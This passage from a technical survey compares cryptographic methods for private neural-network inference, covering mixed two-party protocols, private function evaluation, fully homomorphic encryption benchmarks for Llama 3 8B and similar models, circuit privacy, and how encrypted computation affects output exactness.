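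Yu and colleagues ran the older Cheetah protocol after giving the provider a commercial accelerator for homomorphic encryption. The complete run became only 1.37 times as fast, because most of the remaining time went to sending ciphertexts over a wireless network. Their own protocol, OptiPrime, sends fewer ciphertexts but requires more computation from the provider. It was up to 5.7 times as fast as Cheetah on ordinary processors and up to 4.2 times as fast with the accelerator. If dummy data has to cross the same network, padding could therefore slow a protocol down even when the provider has spare computing power.

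All these times are for protocols that hide the image and the weights. Gazelle also hides a few details of the layers. ROSETTA, the 2026 protocol for language models, doesn't hide the architecture either.

### What the same methods would need for a language model

ResNet-50 does about 4 billion multiply-adds per image, and the 8-billion-parameter language model of the earlier examples does about 8 billion per token. Scaling OptiPrime's 14.6 seconds by the number of multiply-adds gives a rough estimate of half a minute per token. The true figure could be quite different, because an image network reuses each weight at many positions in the image, while a language model generating text for one client uses each weight once per token. The language model's softmax and normalisation also take more work than the image network's ReLU.

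Network delay alone sets a minimum time per token. A transformer layer has about six linear steps that need the other party: the queries, keys and values together, the attention scores, the weighted average, the output projection and the two halves of the feed-forward part. It also has four nonlinear steps: two normalisations, softmax and the activation function. If each step takes a single round trip, a 32-layer model needs 320 round trips per token. These add 0.3 seconds on a local network where a round trip takes 1 millisecond, and 32 seconds on a long-distance connection where it takes 100 milliseconds. A 100-token answer over the slower connection would take at least 53 minutes. Most protocols for softmax need several round trips, so the real delay would be longer.

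The traffic depends on how many numbers the parties pack into each ciphertext. In one encryption setting that Yu and colleagues use, a ciphertext of about 131 KB can hold 8,192 numbers. For the weight matrices of Llama 3 8B, the client would have to send at least 5 such ciphertexts per layer and the provider at least 7, for a total of at least about 50 MB per token over all 32 layers.

The nonlinear steps need more. Each layer has 14,336 activations. If the model used ReLU, a garbled circuit would need roughly 100 AND gates for each activation: about a third to add the shares, a third to select zero or the original number and a third to split the result again. At 32 bytes per gate, this comes to

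$$32 \times 14{,}336 \times 100 \times 32 \approx 1.5\times10^{9}\text{ bytes}$$

or 1.5 GB per token. Llama's actual activation function is more complicated, and this leaves out softmax, normalisation and the products inside attention. Even if those raised the total tenfold, the parties would exchange 15 GB per token, about 2,500 times less than the 38 TB for garbling everything.

A mixed protocol uses less data because it treats linear and nonlinear steps differently, but this requires the client to know which steps are linear. To hide the operations with a universal circuit, the provider would have to treat the whole model as individual gates, which would take an estimated 4.6 to 19 petabytes per token. That is roughly 300,000 to 1.3 million times the 15 GB a mixed protocol uses. The earlier factor of 120 to 500 was relative to garbling the whole model.

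Padding adds much less traffic in a mixed protocol than in one where the parties garble everything. In a mixed protocol, the weights stay with the provider, and traffic grows with the number of values that enter and leave each layer. Doubling every width therefore roughly doubles the traffic, rather than quadrupling it as full garbling would.

### A judgement without a measurement

Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues (2022) write in *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* that hiding a model's architecture is possible in theory but "prohibitively expensive". They cite no source for this and didn't test it. In their setting, the provider sends its encrypted model to an outside server and wants to keep it secret from that server, whereas an ordinary provider runs the model on its own machines and wants to hide it from the client.

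Their experiments measure the overhead of encrypting the weights. When the weights are unencrypted, the server multiplies an encrypted number by an ordinary one. When the weights are encrypted too, each multiplication takes 2.7 times as long at the smallest setting they tested. The server must then shrink the result back to its usual size, which takes about 16 times as long as the original multiplication.

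For a fully connected layer with 2,048 inputs and 128 outputs, encrypting all the weights made the multiplications about 36 times slower. The slowdown was about 4 times when the measurement included a step that both versions need to control the noise in the ciphertexts. The architecture was public in every test, so neither figure measures the overhead of hiding it.

Rizomiliotis and colleagues also tested whether knowing the architecture helps an attacker. With all the weights encrypted, the attacker's copy of the model did no better than random guessing, and they concluded that the architecture alone gives no advantage. But they assumed the attacker didn't have enough data to train a model, which nearly guarantees this result, because someone who knows only the architecture has to train the weights. A competitor with its own training data might benefit much more.

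### Fake neurons and their measured overhead

Several years before the fast protocols above, researchers in Italy treated a network's structure as a secret separate from its weights. In *A Privacy Preserving Protocol for Neural-Network-Based Computation*, Barni, Orlandi and Piva (2006) offered two levels of protection, one for the weights alone and one that also covered the activation functions. Orlandi, Piva and Barni (2007) also set out to keep both the weights and the activation functions secret in *Oblivious Neural Network Computing via Homomorphic Encryption*.

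*Enhancing Privacy in Remote Data Classification* (Piva, Orlandi and colleagues, 2008) presents a protocol that hides how a neural network's neurons are connected, and measures the overhead of hiding how many there are. The client encrypts its input, and the provider computes each neuron's weighted sum on the encrypted values. The client then decrypts the sum, applies the activation function and returns the encrypted result.

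This protocol uses the sigmoid function, $g(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. Because $g(-a) = 1 - g(a)$, the provider can hide a sum's sign from the client by flipping it at random. If the sum is 3, the provider might send −3. The client returns an encryption of $g(-3)$, about 0.05, and the provider subtracts this from 1 to get an encryption of $g(3)$, about 0.95.

The provider receives every result and chooses which ones to feed into the next neuron. The client never sees these choices, so the connections between neurons stay hidden without extra messages or the switches of a universal circuit.

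The client can still count the neurons, so Piva and colleagues add fake ones. They place the real network inside a larger grid of $L$ layers with $M$ neurons each. The fake neurons have random weights and receive inputs like the real ones, but no real neuron uses their output. The client learns only that the network has at most $L \times M$ hidden neurons. The provider also rearranges the neurons before each run so the client can't track a neuron from one run to the next.

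Piva and colleagues tested two small networks on a pair of laptops. One, with 12 hidden neurons, classified sonar echoes, and the other, with 20, ranked nursery-school applications. The embedding ratio is the number of hidden neurons in the grid divided by the number in the real network.

| Embedding ratio | Traffic, sonar network | Traffic, nursery network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 153 KB | 232 KB |
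| 10 | 256 KB | 368 KB |
| 15 | 359 KB | 544 KB |
| 20 | 470 KB | 722 KB |
| 25 | 579 KB | 894 KB |

Time and traffic both grew linearly with the ratio. Extending the traffic line back to a ratio of 1, where there are no fake neurons, gives about 65 KB for the sonar network and 80 KB for the nursery one. Hiding the number of neurons multiplies the traffic by about four at a ratio of 10, which Piva and colleagues recommend as a reasonable compromise, and by nine to eleven at a ratio of 25. The traffic grows by less than the ratio because the input and output neurons don't need padding.

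This is direct evidence that hiding part of a network's structure can have a moderate overhead. Its weakness is the security of the underlying protocol. The client sees the size of every sum, which is 3 in the example whether or not the provider flips the sign. Piva and colleagues accept that the client may learn a little in each run, and rely on fake neurons and rearrangement to make that information useless, but they don't prove that this works. They also used 1,024-bit encryption keys, which are too short by current standards.

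### Private function evaluation for neural networks

Sadeghi and Schneider (2009), in *Generalized Universal Circuits for Secure Evaluation of Private Functions*, object that in the earlier homomorphic protocols, multiplying an encrypted number by a random factor still leaves information about its size, and adding fake neurons still reveals an upper limit on the number of layers and of neurons per layer. They propose a universal circuit for neural networks and give a security proof for parties that follow the protocol. The client learns the number of inputs, outputs and neurons and the largest number of inputs to any neuron, but not how the neurons are connected.

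Ordinary universal circuits use two-input gates, so they have to split each neuron into many gates and hide the wiring among all of them. Sadeghi and Schneider treat a whole neuron as one block. Every neuron does the same arithmetic, so their circuit hides only which values go into which neuron. In their practical example, it has half the overhead of the best earlier universal circuit.

Their size formulas give an idea of the extra factor over ordinary secure computation. Suppose the network has 16 inputs, 4 outputs and $k$ neurons, each with 8 one-bit inputs and a one-bit output. For one of their constructions, the size is about

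$$2k^2 + (41 + g)k + 2k$$

where $g$ is the number of gates that compute one neuron. Without hiding the connections, the circuit would have only $gk$ gates. If $g$ is 150, a plausible figure for 8-bit weights, the results are:

| Neurons | Connections visible | Connections hidden | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4,800 gates | 8,200 gates | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 150,000 gates | 2.2 million gates | 15 |

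For small networks, hiding the connections less than doubles the size of the circuit. The factor grows with the network because each neuron might take its inputs from any earlier one, so the number of possible connections rises with the square of the number of neurons, $k$. Sadeghi and Schneider have another construction for larger networks, whose size grows only somewhat faster than $k$. Their protocol needs a single round of communication, whereas the protocol with fake neurons needs one for every layer.

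Most of this flexibility is wasted on a transformer, whose weight matrices have no connections to hide because every output depends on every input.

Holz, Kiss and colleagues (2020), in *Linear-Complexity Private Function Evaluation is Practical*, improved Katz and Malka's linear-cost protocol, which avoids universal circuits. In outline, it works like this:

1. The client draws random keys for the output of every gate and sends them to the provider in encrypted form.
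2. The provider copies each encrypted key to the gate inputs that need it, disguises the copies and returns them.
3. The client decrypts the disguised keys and uses them to build the garbled tables. It can't tell which output leads to which input.
4. The provider evaluates the garbled circuit.

If all the gates are NAND gates, the client doesn't learn anything from their types either.

In *Linear-Complexity Private Function Evaluation is Practical*, Holz and colleagues found that their version of this protocol sends less data than a universal circuit at every circuit size, and needs less computation once a circuit has more than a few thousand gates. Cryptographers had believed that the public-key encryption in steps 1 and 2 made the protocol slower in practice than a universal circuit. According to the paper's published data, they ran their version between two servers, on a local network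 at 10 gigabits per second and on a simulated long-distance network at 100 megabits per second.

These results come from general circuits, which are much smaller than a language model. The 8-billion-parameter model needs an estimated 4.8 trillion gates per token, including XOR and copying gates. If each gate takes three 64-byte public-key ciphertexts and a 64-byte table, each token requires about 1.2 petabytes of data, which would take 11 days to send at 10 gigabits per second. This amount of data is a fifteenth of the larger estimate for the universal circuit, but 32 times what is needed to garble the model with its wiring visible.

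Computation would take even longer than the transfer. With one public-key operation per ciphertext and 20,000 operations per second on each of 32 processor cores, computing a single token would take about 260 days. Converting the model to NAND gates would increase both figures.

A protocol that works directly with whole numbers could avoid most of these gates. *Private Function Evaluation with Linear Complexity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends private function evaluation to arithmetic circuits, in which one gate adds or multiplies two whole numbers. Earlier protocols of this kind for several parties handled only individual bits, and their work grew with the square of the number of parties, while the new protocol's work grows in proportion to that number. The slower growth matters little when the only parties are a provider and one client, but the arithmetic gates could still help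 a lot.

Eight billion multiply-adds need only 16 billion arithmetic gates, 300 times fewer than the estimate above. But each of those gates would need more work than a single-bit gate, and softmax is hard to express using only additions and multiplications. A growth rate isn't enough to work out the net effect, so the time per token for a language model would have to be measured.

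## Benchmarks of inference on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the provider runs the whole model on encrypted data by itself. The client takes no part between sending the prompt and receiving the answer, so it sees no intermediate steps from which to count layers or recognise the activation function. The provider needs no universal circuit to hide the wiring, because the wiring never leaves its machines. The client keeps a secret key and sends, with its encrypted prompt, evaluation keys that let the provider compute on the encrypted data without reading it. The provider's weights stay unencrypted.

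The transformer systems timed below use CKKS, an encryption scheme that computes on approximate real numbers and packs up to 32,768 of them into one ciphertext.

Some designs still leave part of the model with the client. In Themis, the system described in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, the client looks up the embeddings before encrypting them. This suits an open model, but a provider keeping its model secret would have to give the client its embedding table, which reveals the model's width and, in Llama 3 8B, holds about 525 million of the 8 billion weights.

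The provider can avoid this by looking up embeddings under encryption. For each token, the client sends an encrypted one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the table picks out the right row:

$$[0,1,0]\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\2&5\\3&3\end{pmatrix} = [2,5]$$

Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, use this method for the tokens the model generates. For a 128-token prompt and Llama 3's vocabulary, the one-hot vectors would fill about 501 ciphertexts, compared with 16 for the embeddings. The client would upload about 31 times as much data but learn only the vocabulary's size, which it needs anyway to read the answer.

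### What the client can still infer

The encryption parameters can reveal how deep the model is. A ciphertext supports only a limited number of consecutive multiplications, called levels. Li and colleagues explain in their survey that "levelled" schemes require the maximum depth in advance, so a client that sets up such a scheme learns an upper bound on the model's depth. Bootstrapping, which restores a ciphertext's levels so the computation can continue, removes this bound. Kanpak and Unat use the same parameters for models with 6 and 12 layers and in their projections for an 80-layer model.

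The evaluation keys are a subtler clue to the model's structure. The provider often has to rotate a ciphertext, which shifts all its numbers by some distance, and each distance needs its own key. If the provider chooses the distances to suit one model, the list may reflect the shapes of that model's matrices. The provider could instead ask every client for keys to the distances 1, 2, 4 and so on, and combine those rotations to make the others. A rotation by 13 would then take three steps (8, 4 and 1), and an average rotation seven or eight. A large standard set of keys would be faster but would need more memory, and Kanpak and Unat's keys already fill almost 50 GiB.

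Response time also depends on the model's structure. Kanpak and Unat derive a formula that gives the number of bootstraps per token from the number of layers, the context length and a few other dimensions. The formula helps the provider plan a run, but a client that knows the provider's hardware could use it to work backward from the response time and estimate the number of layers. The provider can prevent this by holding every answer until a fixed deadline. To make a 32-layer model look like a 48-layer one, it would take about 50% longer to return each answer, without computing any dummy layers.

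### Circuit privacy and its overhead

Even a single returned ciphertext can contain traces of the computation, because encryption adds a small random error, called noise, to each number, and every operation changes that noise. According to *PRAG* (2026), additions increase it gradually, rotations usually add more, and multiplications add the most. *HECO* (2022), a paper on a compiler for fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) programs, warns that FHE doesn't provide circuit privacy by default, so a client might learn something about the circuit.

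Suppose the provider encodes the answer 7 as 7,000,000. One circuit returns 7,000,003 and another returns 7,000,011. Both round to 7, but the client has the secret key and can see the 3 or the 11 before rounding.

Noise flooding adds a much larger random number to the result. If the provider adds a whole number between −100,000 and 100,000, the answer still rounds to 7. Each circuit can then produce 200,001 different results, and the other circuit can produce all but 8 of them, so the client does only about 0.004% better than guessing at telling the circuits apart. Cryptographers often aim for an advantage of about one in a trillion ($2^{40}$), which requires flooding noise about a trillion times as large as the noise it hides.

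The length of a ciphertext can also reveal something about the computation, because some schemes shorten ciphertexts as it proceeds. *Optimal Communication Unbalanced Private Set Union* (2024) therefore floods the result with noise and shortens it as far as possible, which also reduces traffic.

In a scheme that returns exact whole numbers, flooding should add little overhead. The provider needs about 40 spare bits in the final ciphertext, less than the 59 bits that Themis uses for one level. Flooding is harder in CKKS, which doesn't separate the noise from the answer. In Themis, a single bootstrap can introduce an error of about $10^{-4}$. Noise a trillion times larger would be about $10^{8}$, which would make the answer unreadable. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) describes the same trade-off for noise that protects the client's secret key, where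 wider noise protects the key better but reduces precision.

A provider that uses CKKS could return a one-hot vector for the chosen token, so the client only has to tell 0 from 1. Flooding noise of up to about 0.4 would then not stop the client from reading the token, but that is only 4,000 times the error from one bootstrap. Each answer also contains thousands of entries, so a client might average away some of the noise.

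The other main remedy is to sanitise the ciphertext. The provider bootstraps it several times, adding a little fresh noise each time, until the ciphertext depends only on the message. Kanpak and Unat's bootstraps take 0.37 seconds each, and the one-hot vector for GPT-2 small fills four ciphertexts. One round would take about 1.5 seconds and ten rounds about 15 seconds, which is 3% of the 544 seconds their system takes per token. This estimate shows only the rough scale, because a CKKS bootstrap keeps the earlier error and adds to it. Full sanitising would need a scheme with exact arithmetic, at least for the last step.

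*Private Collection Matching Protocols* (2022) reports that two widely used FHE libraries, Lattigo and Microsoft SEAL, didn't provide circuit privacy. The proofs for flooding also assumed that the client created its keys honestly and encrypted its input freshly, and no known method protected against a malicious client. The paper's protocols left out flooding because of its overhead. The paper argued that an attacker could learn little from the noise, partly because the noise could carry much less information than the server's data contained. That argument works well for billions of weights but less well for a model's structure, since the number of layers or the choice of activation function takes only a few bits to describe.

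### Why encrypted inference is slow

Circuit privacy adds to the base overhead of FHE, which the provider incurs even when the whole model is public. Ciphertext size is one reason for the base overhead. With the bootstrapping parameters in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a full-size ciphertext takes up about 23 MB, or about 700 bytes for each of its 32,768 numbers, compared with 2 bytes in an ordinary 16-bit format.

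Matrix products then need rotations, because the provider can add or multiply two ciphertexts only position by position. Take the matrix from the Talaria example, with rows $[2,1]$ and $[0,3]$, and the input $[1,2]$. The provider splits the matrix into its diagonals, $[2,3]$ and $[0,1]$. It multiplies the first by the input and the second by the input rotated one place (with $\odot$ for position-by-position multiplication):

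$$[2,3]\odot[1,2] + [0,1]\odot[2,1] = [2,6]+[0,1] = [2,7]$$

A square matrix of width 4,096 has 4,096 diagonals and would need almost as many rotations, although a standard shortcut reduces the number of rotations to about 128.

In *MOAI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid rotations in products with the weights by giving each column of $X$ its own ciphertext. They tested this on BERT-base, a small language model with about 110 million parameters that classifies text. Its matrix products need 9,648 rotations in MOAI, compared with 22,224 and over 221,184 in two earlier FHE systems, THOR and NEXUS. But a column for a 128-token prompt fills only 128 of a ciphertext's 32,768 positions, so the provider has to process 256 prompts together to fill it.

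Bootstrapping is often the slowest step. It accounts for about 74% of the GPU time in Zhang and colleagues' system and, by Kanpak and Unat's figures, about 73% of the time per generated token. In Themis it takes about 21% of the time for a typical layer, less than the feed-forward part. Preparing the weights can also be slow, even though they stay unencrypted. When Themis adapted THOR's layout to Llama 3 8B, each layer needed 425,984 encoded pieces of weight data, and preparing them took longer than the multiplications. Reusing the pieces was one of the changes that cut the time for the whole model from 1,652 to 366 seconds.

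CKKS can't compute softmax, normalisation or most activation functions directly, so the provider replaces them with polynomials or repeated arithmetic. For GELU, Kanpak and Unat use a polynomial of degree 47. Each multiplication can at most double the degree, so evaluating this polynomial uses at least six of the 13 levels available after a bootstrap.

Softmax takes more steps. Themis first scales the attention scores down so that a short polynomial can approximate the exponential. It then reverses the scaling in rounds, each of which effectively doubles the scores by squaring the softmax fractions and dividing them by their new total. For example, one round turns 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.36 and 0.16, and then into 0.69 and 0.31. Most layers need two rounds, and the last needs five. Themis sets the input range of each polynomial from sample texts plus a safety margin, but an unusual prompt could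 still produce values outside that range and give a wrong result.

*GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) describes an alternative that uses lookup tables. This method uses another encryption scheme, TFHE, whose bootstrapping step can apply a function while it refreshes the ciphertext. With either method, a provider can keep an unusual activation function private instead of listing it in a public template.

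### Choices that the provider can't see

A provider that can't read the data can't use it to choose which step to run next. To select between two results, it has to compute both, multiply one by an encrypted 1 and the other by an encrypted 0, and add them. The direct method for a mixture-of-experts model is therefore to run every expert for every token. The router also has to find the highest scores, which requires comparisons that are hard to express as polynomials. The recent benchmarks below all use dense models, so they probably understate the overhead for many current models.

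Picking the next token raises the same problem. In *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025), Rho, Seo and colleagues call next-token prediction a key obstacle to encrypted text generation. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) introduces CutMax, which avoids comparisons by repeatedly sharpening the token scores until one is close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

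Kanpak and Unat use CutMax to run the whole generation loop on the provider's side. CutMax outputs a one-hot vector, which the provider multiplies by the embedding table to get the input for the next step. This adds little to the total. Going from a vocabulary of 65 tokens to GPT-2's full vocabulary increased the number of bootstraps in an unoptimised step by 18, or less than 0.5%.

They also considered letting the client decrypt the scores and pick each token. They estimated that this would save the provider only 2.2% of its time and require the client to stay online for 4.72 hours to generate 16 tokens. It would also show the client the sampling rule and a score for every token in the vocabulary.

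The provider can't see whether the model has finished its answer, so the parties have to fix the number of tokens in advance. A short answer therefore takes as much time as a long one, as it would with an obfuscated circuit.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

NEXUS, the first transformer system of this kind to use only FHE, has no reliable time for a whole model because, as Zhang and colleagues report, its designers timed the steps separately and left out the conversions between them. THOR later ran BERT-base from start to finish. You and colleagues compared their results with those of Sylph, another recent system, which they reimplemented from its paper. *Cachemir* (2026) presents a system that stores encrypted keys and values from earlier tokens. A dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

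| System | Model | Encrypted prompt tokens | Hardware | Time | What it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base | 128 | 1 A100 | 602 seconds | One forward pass |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT-base | 128 | 1 H200 | 141 seconds per prompt, averaged over 256 | One forward pass |
| You and colleagues | BERT-base | 128 | 1 A100 | 24.6 seconds | One forward pass |
| You and colleagues | BERT-base | 128 | 8 H100s | 4.9 seconds | One forward pass |
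| Themis | Llama 3 8B | 128 | 1 H100 | 366 seconds | One forward pass |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 128 | 1 H100 | 94.5 seconds | One forward pass |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 128 | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds | One forward pass |
| Sylph | Llama 3 8B | 128 | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 20 seconds | One forward pass |
| *Cachemir* | Llama 3 8B | – | GPU | Under 100 seconds per token | Decoding, with each next token supplied from outside |
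| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | 32 | 1 H100 | 4,630 seconds for the prompt, then 544 per token | Generation entirely on the server |

You et al. used better software to run THOR's method about 24 times as fast as its designers had on the same type of GPU. Adding GPUs helps less. Llama 3 8B ran only 3.7 times as fast on eight H100s as on one, because some steps have to wait for others.

Zhang and colleagues' 141 seconds is an average over a batch of 256 prompts. The full batch takes about ten hours, so a single client would wait far longer than 141 seconds. The 366 seconds for Themis may not be for the usual level of security. Its encryption modulus seems to be at least 2,184 bits long (37 factors of 59 or 60 bits). Zhang and colleagues used a modulus of 1,743 bits in total with the same ring dimension to reach 128-bit security under a published standard, and a longer modulus at the same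 dimension weakens the encryption.

Only Kanpak and Unat's system selected each token and fed it back into the model without the client. They used random weights, but this doesn't affect the timing because the operations are the same for any weights. Their optimisations cut the time per generated token from 4,715 to 544 seconds. For Llama 3 8B, they estimate at least 1,569 seconds per token, based on the number of bootstraps alone.

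The sources don't give times for ordinary inference on the same machines, but memory speed gives a rough minimum. An H100 reads 3.35 TB per second, so it needs about 5 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of weights in Llama 3 8B. An unprotected forward pass over 128 tokens probably takes 5 to 10 milliseconds. By that estimate, the 94.5 seconds that You and colleagues report on one H100 is about 10,000 to 20,000 times as long. At Cachemir's upper limit of 100 seconds per token, a 100-token answer would take almost three hours, even without encrypted token selection. The difference in hardware use would be even larger, because an ordinary server can read the weights once for many clients.

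This slowdown is mostly the overhead of hiding the prompt. The earlier estimate for a mixed two-party protocol, which reveals the structure to the client, was roughly half a minute per token for a model of the same size. Cachemir takes perhaps three times as long and keeps the layers on the provider's side. Sending a garbled universal circuit would take at least 43 days per token, over 37,000 times the upper bound on Cachemir's time. These comparisons are loose, because the mixed-protocol figure is a projection from an image network and the hardware differs. Still, they suggest that a provider that already accepts the base overhead of FHE can hide most of its model's structure with little additional overhead.

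### Returning some steps to the client

A provider can avoid polynomial approximations and bootstrapping by sending the steps that are hard to compute on encrypted data back to the client. The client can use the exact nonlinear functions, and each fresh encryption it returns starts with little noise. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) uses this approach for a model of genetic sequences. The paper also describes Safhire, a similar system in which the client decrypts an intermediate result, applies the nonlinear function and returns a fresh encryption. In a hybrid protocol from Concrete ML, the client computes attention and activations while the server computes the linear layers.

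But the client then learns most of what FHE had hidden, as it does in the interactive protocols. It may also learn the weights if the provider doesn't disguise the intermediate values, because it gets the same input-output pairs that Talaria's confidential virtual machine has to withhold. About 32 prompts of 128 tokens could supply enough pairs to solve for most matrices in Llama 3 8B. Exposing the weights isn't a problem for the genomic system, because its model's weights are already public.

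## Tests of whether the output stays exact

Huang and colleagues objected to hiding a model's structure partly because of speed and partly because they expected it to change the output. They designed Talaria to return exactly what the original model would. Whether a system counts as exact depends on what its designers compare.

### Four standards

The loosest standard is similar task accuracy, meaning the protected model gets about as many test questions right as the original. A stricter standard requires the model's score for each possible answer or next token to stay nearly the same. A still stricter one requires the same tokens, so that the client reads the same text. The strictest also requires every number behind the text to be identical, bit for bit.

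Many papers that claim no loss report only accuracy. *CipherFormer* (Wang and Kuang, 2024), for example, describes an early two-party protocol for small transformers that classify text. When the model sorted Yelp reviews into positive and negative, its accuracy was 91.73% without protection and 91.80% with it. As many as 16.5% of the individual answers could still have changed, because an answer that goes from right to wrong cancels out one that goes from wrong to right.

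Accuracy is popular because test sets come with correct labels, which makes systems easy to compare, and because many users care about little else. But small errors in a classifier's scores often leave its accuracy unchanged, because it chooses only once, among a few labels. If the original model gives "positive" a score of 95%, only a large error changes the answer. A text generator chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens each time it writes one, so small errors have more chances to change its output.

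### How one token changes the rest

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) shows two runs of the same model on the same question, both using greedy decoding, which always takes the top-scoring token. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, rounding differences changed "know" to 46.64% and "have" to 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

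Once one token differs, the two answers diverge, because each later token depends on the ones before it. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), most tiny errors don't change the top token, but when the top two tokens are nearly tied, an error can change everything that follows.

Long answers are therefore much harder to reproduce. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a 100-token answer would stay the same about 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never.

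### Ordinary inference varies too

Yuan and colleagues ran four models without any cryptography under 12 configurations, which varied the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 prompts). With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of maths problems, over 90% of the answers diverged somewhere across the 12 configurations in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit floating point. On a harder set of 30 problems, the model's BF16 accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across configurations.

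The differences come from rounding. BF16 can't represent any number between 1 and 1.0078125, so the order of an addition matters:

$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 \to 1.0078125 \qquad (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \to 1$$

In the first sum, the two small numbers together are just large enough to make the result round up. In the second, the computer adds them to 1 one at a time, and each is lost to rounding.

A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the split depends on the size of the input. According to *LLM-42* (2026), this is why a server that groups requests into batches of varying size can return different text for the same prompt. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for any one batch, but the client cannot control which batch its request joins.

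The original model's output is well defined only for a particular GPU, batch size and software version, so a fair test of exactness has to keep these the same in both runs.

Padding has the same problem even without encryption. The extra zeros add nothing to a sum, but a larger matrix may make the GPU add the other numbers in a different order. Padding a floating-point model to hide its width could therefore change the last bits of the scores, and occasionally the output token.

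Using 32-bit arithmetic throughout makes such changes rare, but Yuan and colleagues report that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits one matrix at a time. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that fixes the order of addition instead. It produced bit-identical matrix products on three GPU architectures for every matrix shape tested. But the order still depends on the shape, so a padded model would give repeatable answers that might not match the unpadded model's.

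### How encrypted computation changes the numbers

Cryptographic protocols add larger errors. Many work with whole numbers, so they store fractions in fixed-point form, as multiples of a small unit. Wang and Kuang use 20-bit numbers with 9 bits after the binary point, which makes the unit 1/512, so they have to round 0.1 to 51/512, or about 0.0996. When they reduced every number to 16 bits, with 7 after the point, accuracy on a news-classification test fell from 87.70% to 58.46%.

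Multiplication then doubles the number of digits after the point, and the parties have to cut the extra ones off. This is harder when each party has only a share of the number. Suppose the modulus is 1,000 and the shares are 627 and 496, which add up to 1,123 and wrap around to 123. Cutting off the last digit should give 12. If each party cuts the last digit off its own share, they have 62 and 49, which add up to 111. Subtracting 100 to correct for the wraparound leaves 11. To get 12 whatever the shares are, the parties need an extra protocol that works out whether the digits they cut off would have produced a carry.

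The polynomials that replace softmax and activation functions are a third source of error, because they almost never match those functions exactly. Raising their degree reduces the error but slows the computation.

Some designers go further and replace the function with a different one. Wang and Kuang replace the exponentials in softmax with ReLU. For the scores 2, 1 and −1, ordinary softmax gives about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, while their version gives 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Their first optimisation also removes the division that makes the fractions add up to one and changes the order of the matrix products. Their second reduces the numbers in the nonlinear steps to 8 bits. Accuracy on three test sets was as follows:

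| Version of the model | Yelp | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 91.73% | 83.46% | 90.57% |
| Protected | 91.80% | 75.25% | 87.70% |
| Protected, with first optimisation | 91.79% | 78.40% | 90.02% |
| Protected, with both optimisations | 91.79% | 78.45% | 90.03% |

On IMDB film reviews, the protected model lost about eight percentage points of accuracy, and the optimisations recovered three, even though the first optimisation moves the attention step further from the original. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of exactness, because a different model can do the same task well. These models are also tiny, with a single layer and a width of 32 or 64.

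A replacement function usually works well only after some retraining, which also changes the weights. The retrained model may be good, but it would give the client different text from the provider's ordinary service.

### Tests on models that generate text

Perplexity, a common test for text generators, measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

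*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* reports a test of Themis, the encrypted version of Llama 3 8B, on 1,016 tokens from eight passages. Perplexity rose from 12.67 in the original model to 12.79 after polynomials replaced the nonlinear functions, which means the average probability of the correct token fell from about 7.9% to 7.8%. The two scores are close, although an average can hide larger changes that cancel out.

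The polynomial model ran without encryption in that test. The September 2026 paper has a placeholder, "XXX", where the perplexity of the encrypted run should be. Its only check of tokens under encryption used one 128-token prompt, and the system produced the expected next token in all three repetitions. This is too little evidence to tell how often a longer answer would change.

The same tests also show how much time tighter approximation adds. With an error limit of $2^{-12}$ for every nonlinear function, which is still not exact, the feed-forward part of a layer took 4.30 seconds. That is 8% longer than the 3.98 seconds it took with looser limits, including one 82 times as loose for the activation function. Perplexity stayed at 12.79 with the looser limits.

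Errors can build up when the server feeds each encrypted token back into the model. Rho and colleagues prove that a polynomial method for random sampling can't always produce a perfect one-hot vector, because the choice of token jumps abruptly from one to the next and a polynomial can't jump. With the small embedding table used earlier, a vector of $[0.04, 0.93, 0.02]$ instead of $[0,1,0]$ gives

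$$[0.04,0.93,0.02]\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\2&5\\3&3\end{pmatrix} = [2.08,4.75]$$

instead of $[2,5]$. The client, who takes the largest entry, still reads the second token. The model continues from a mixture of all three.

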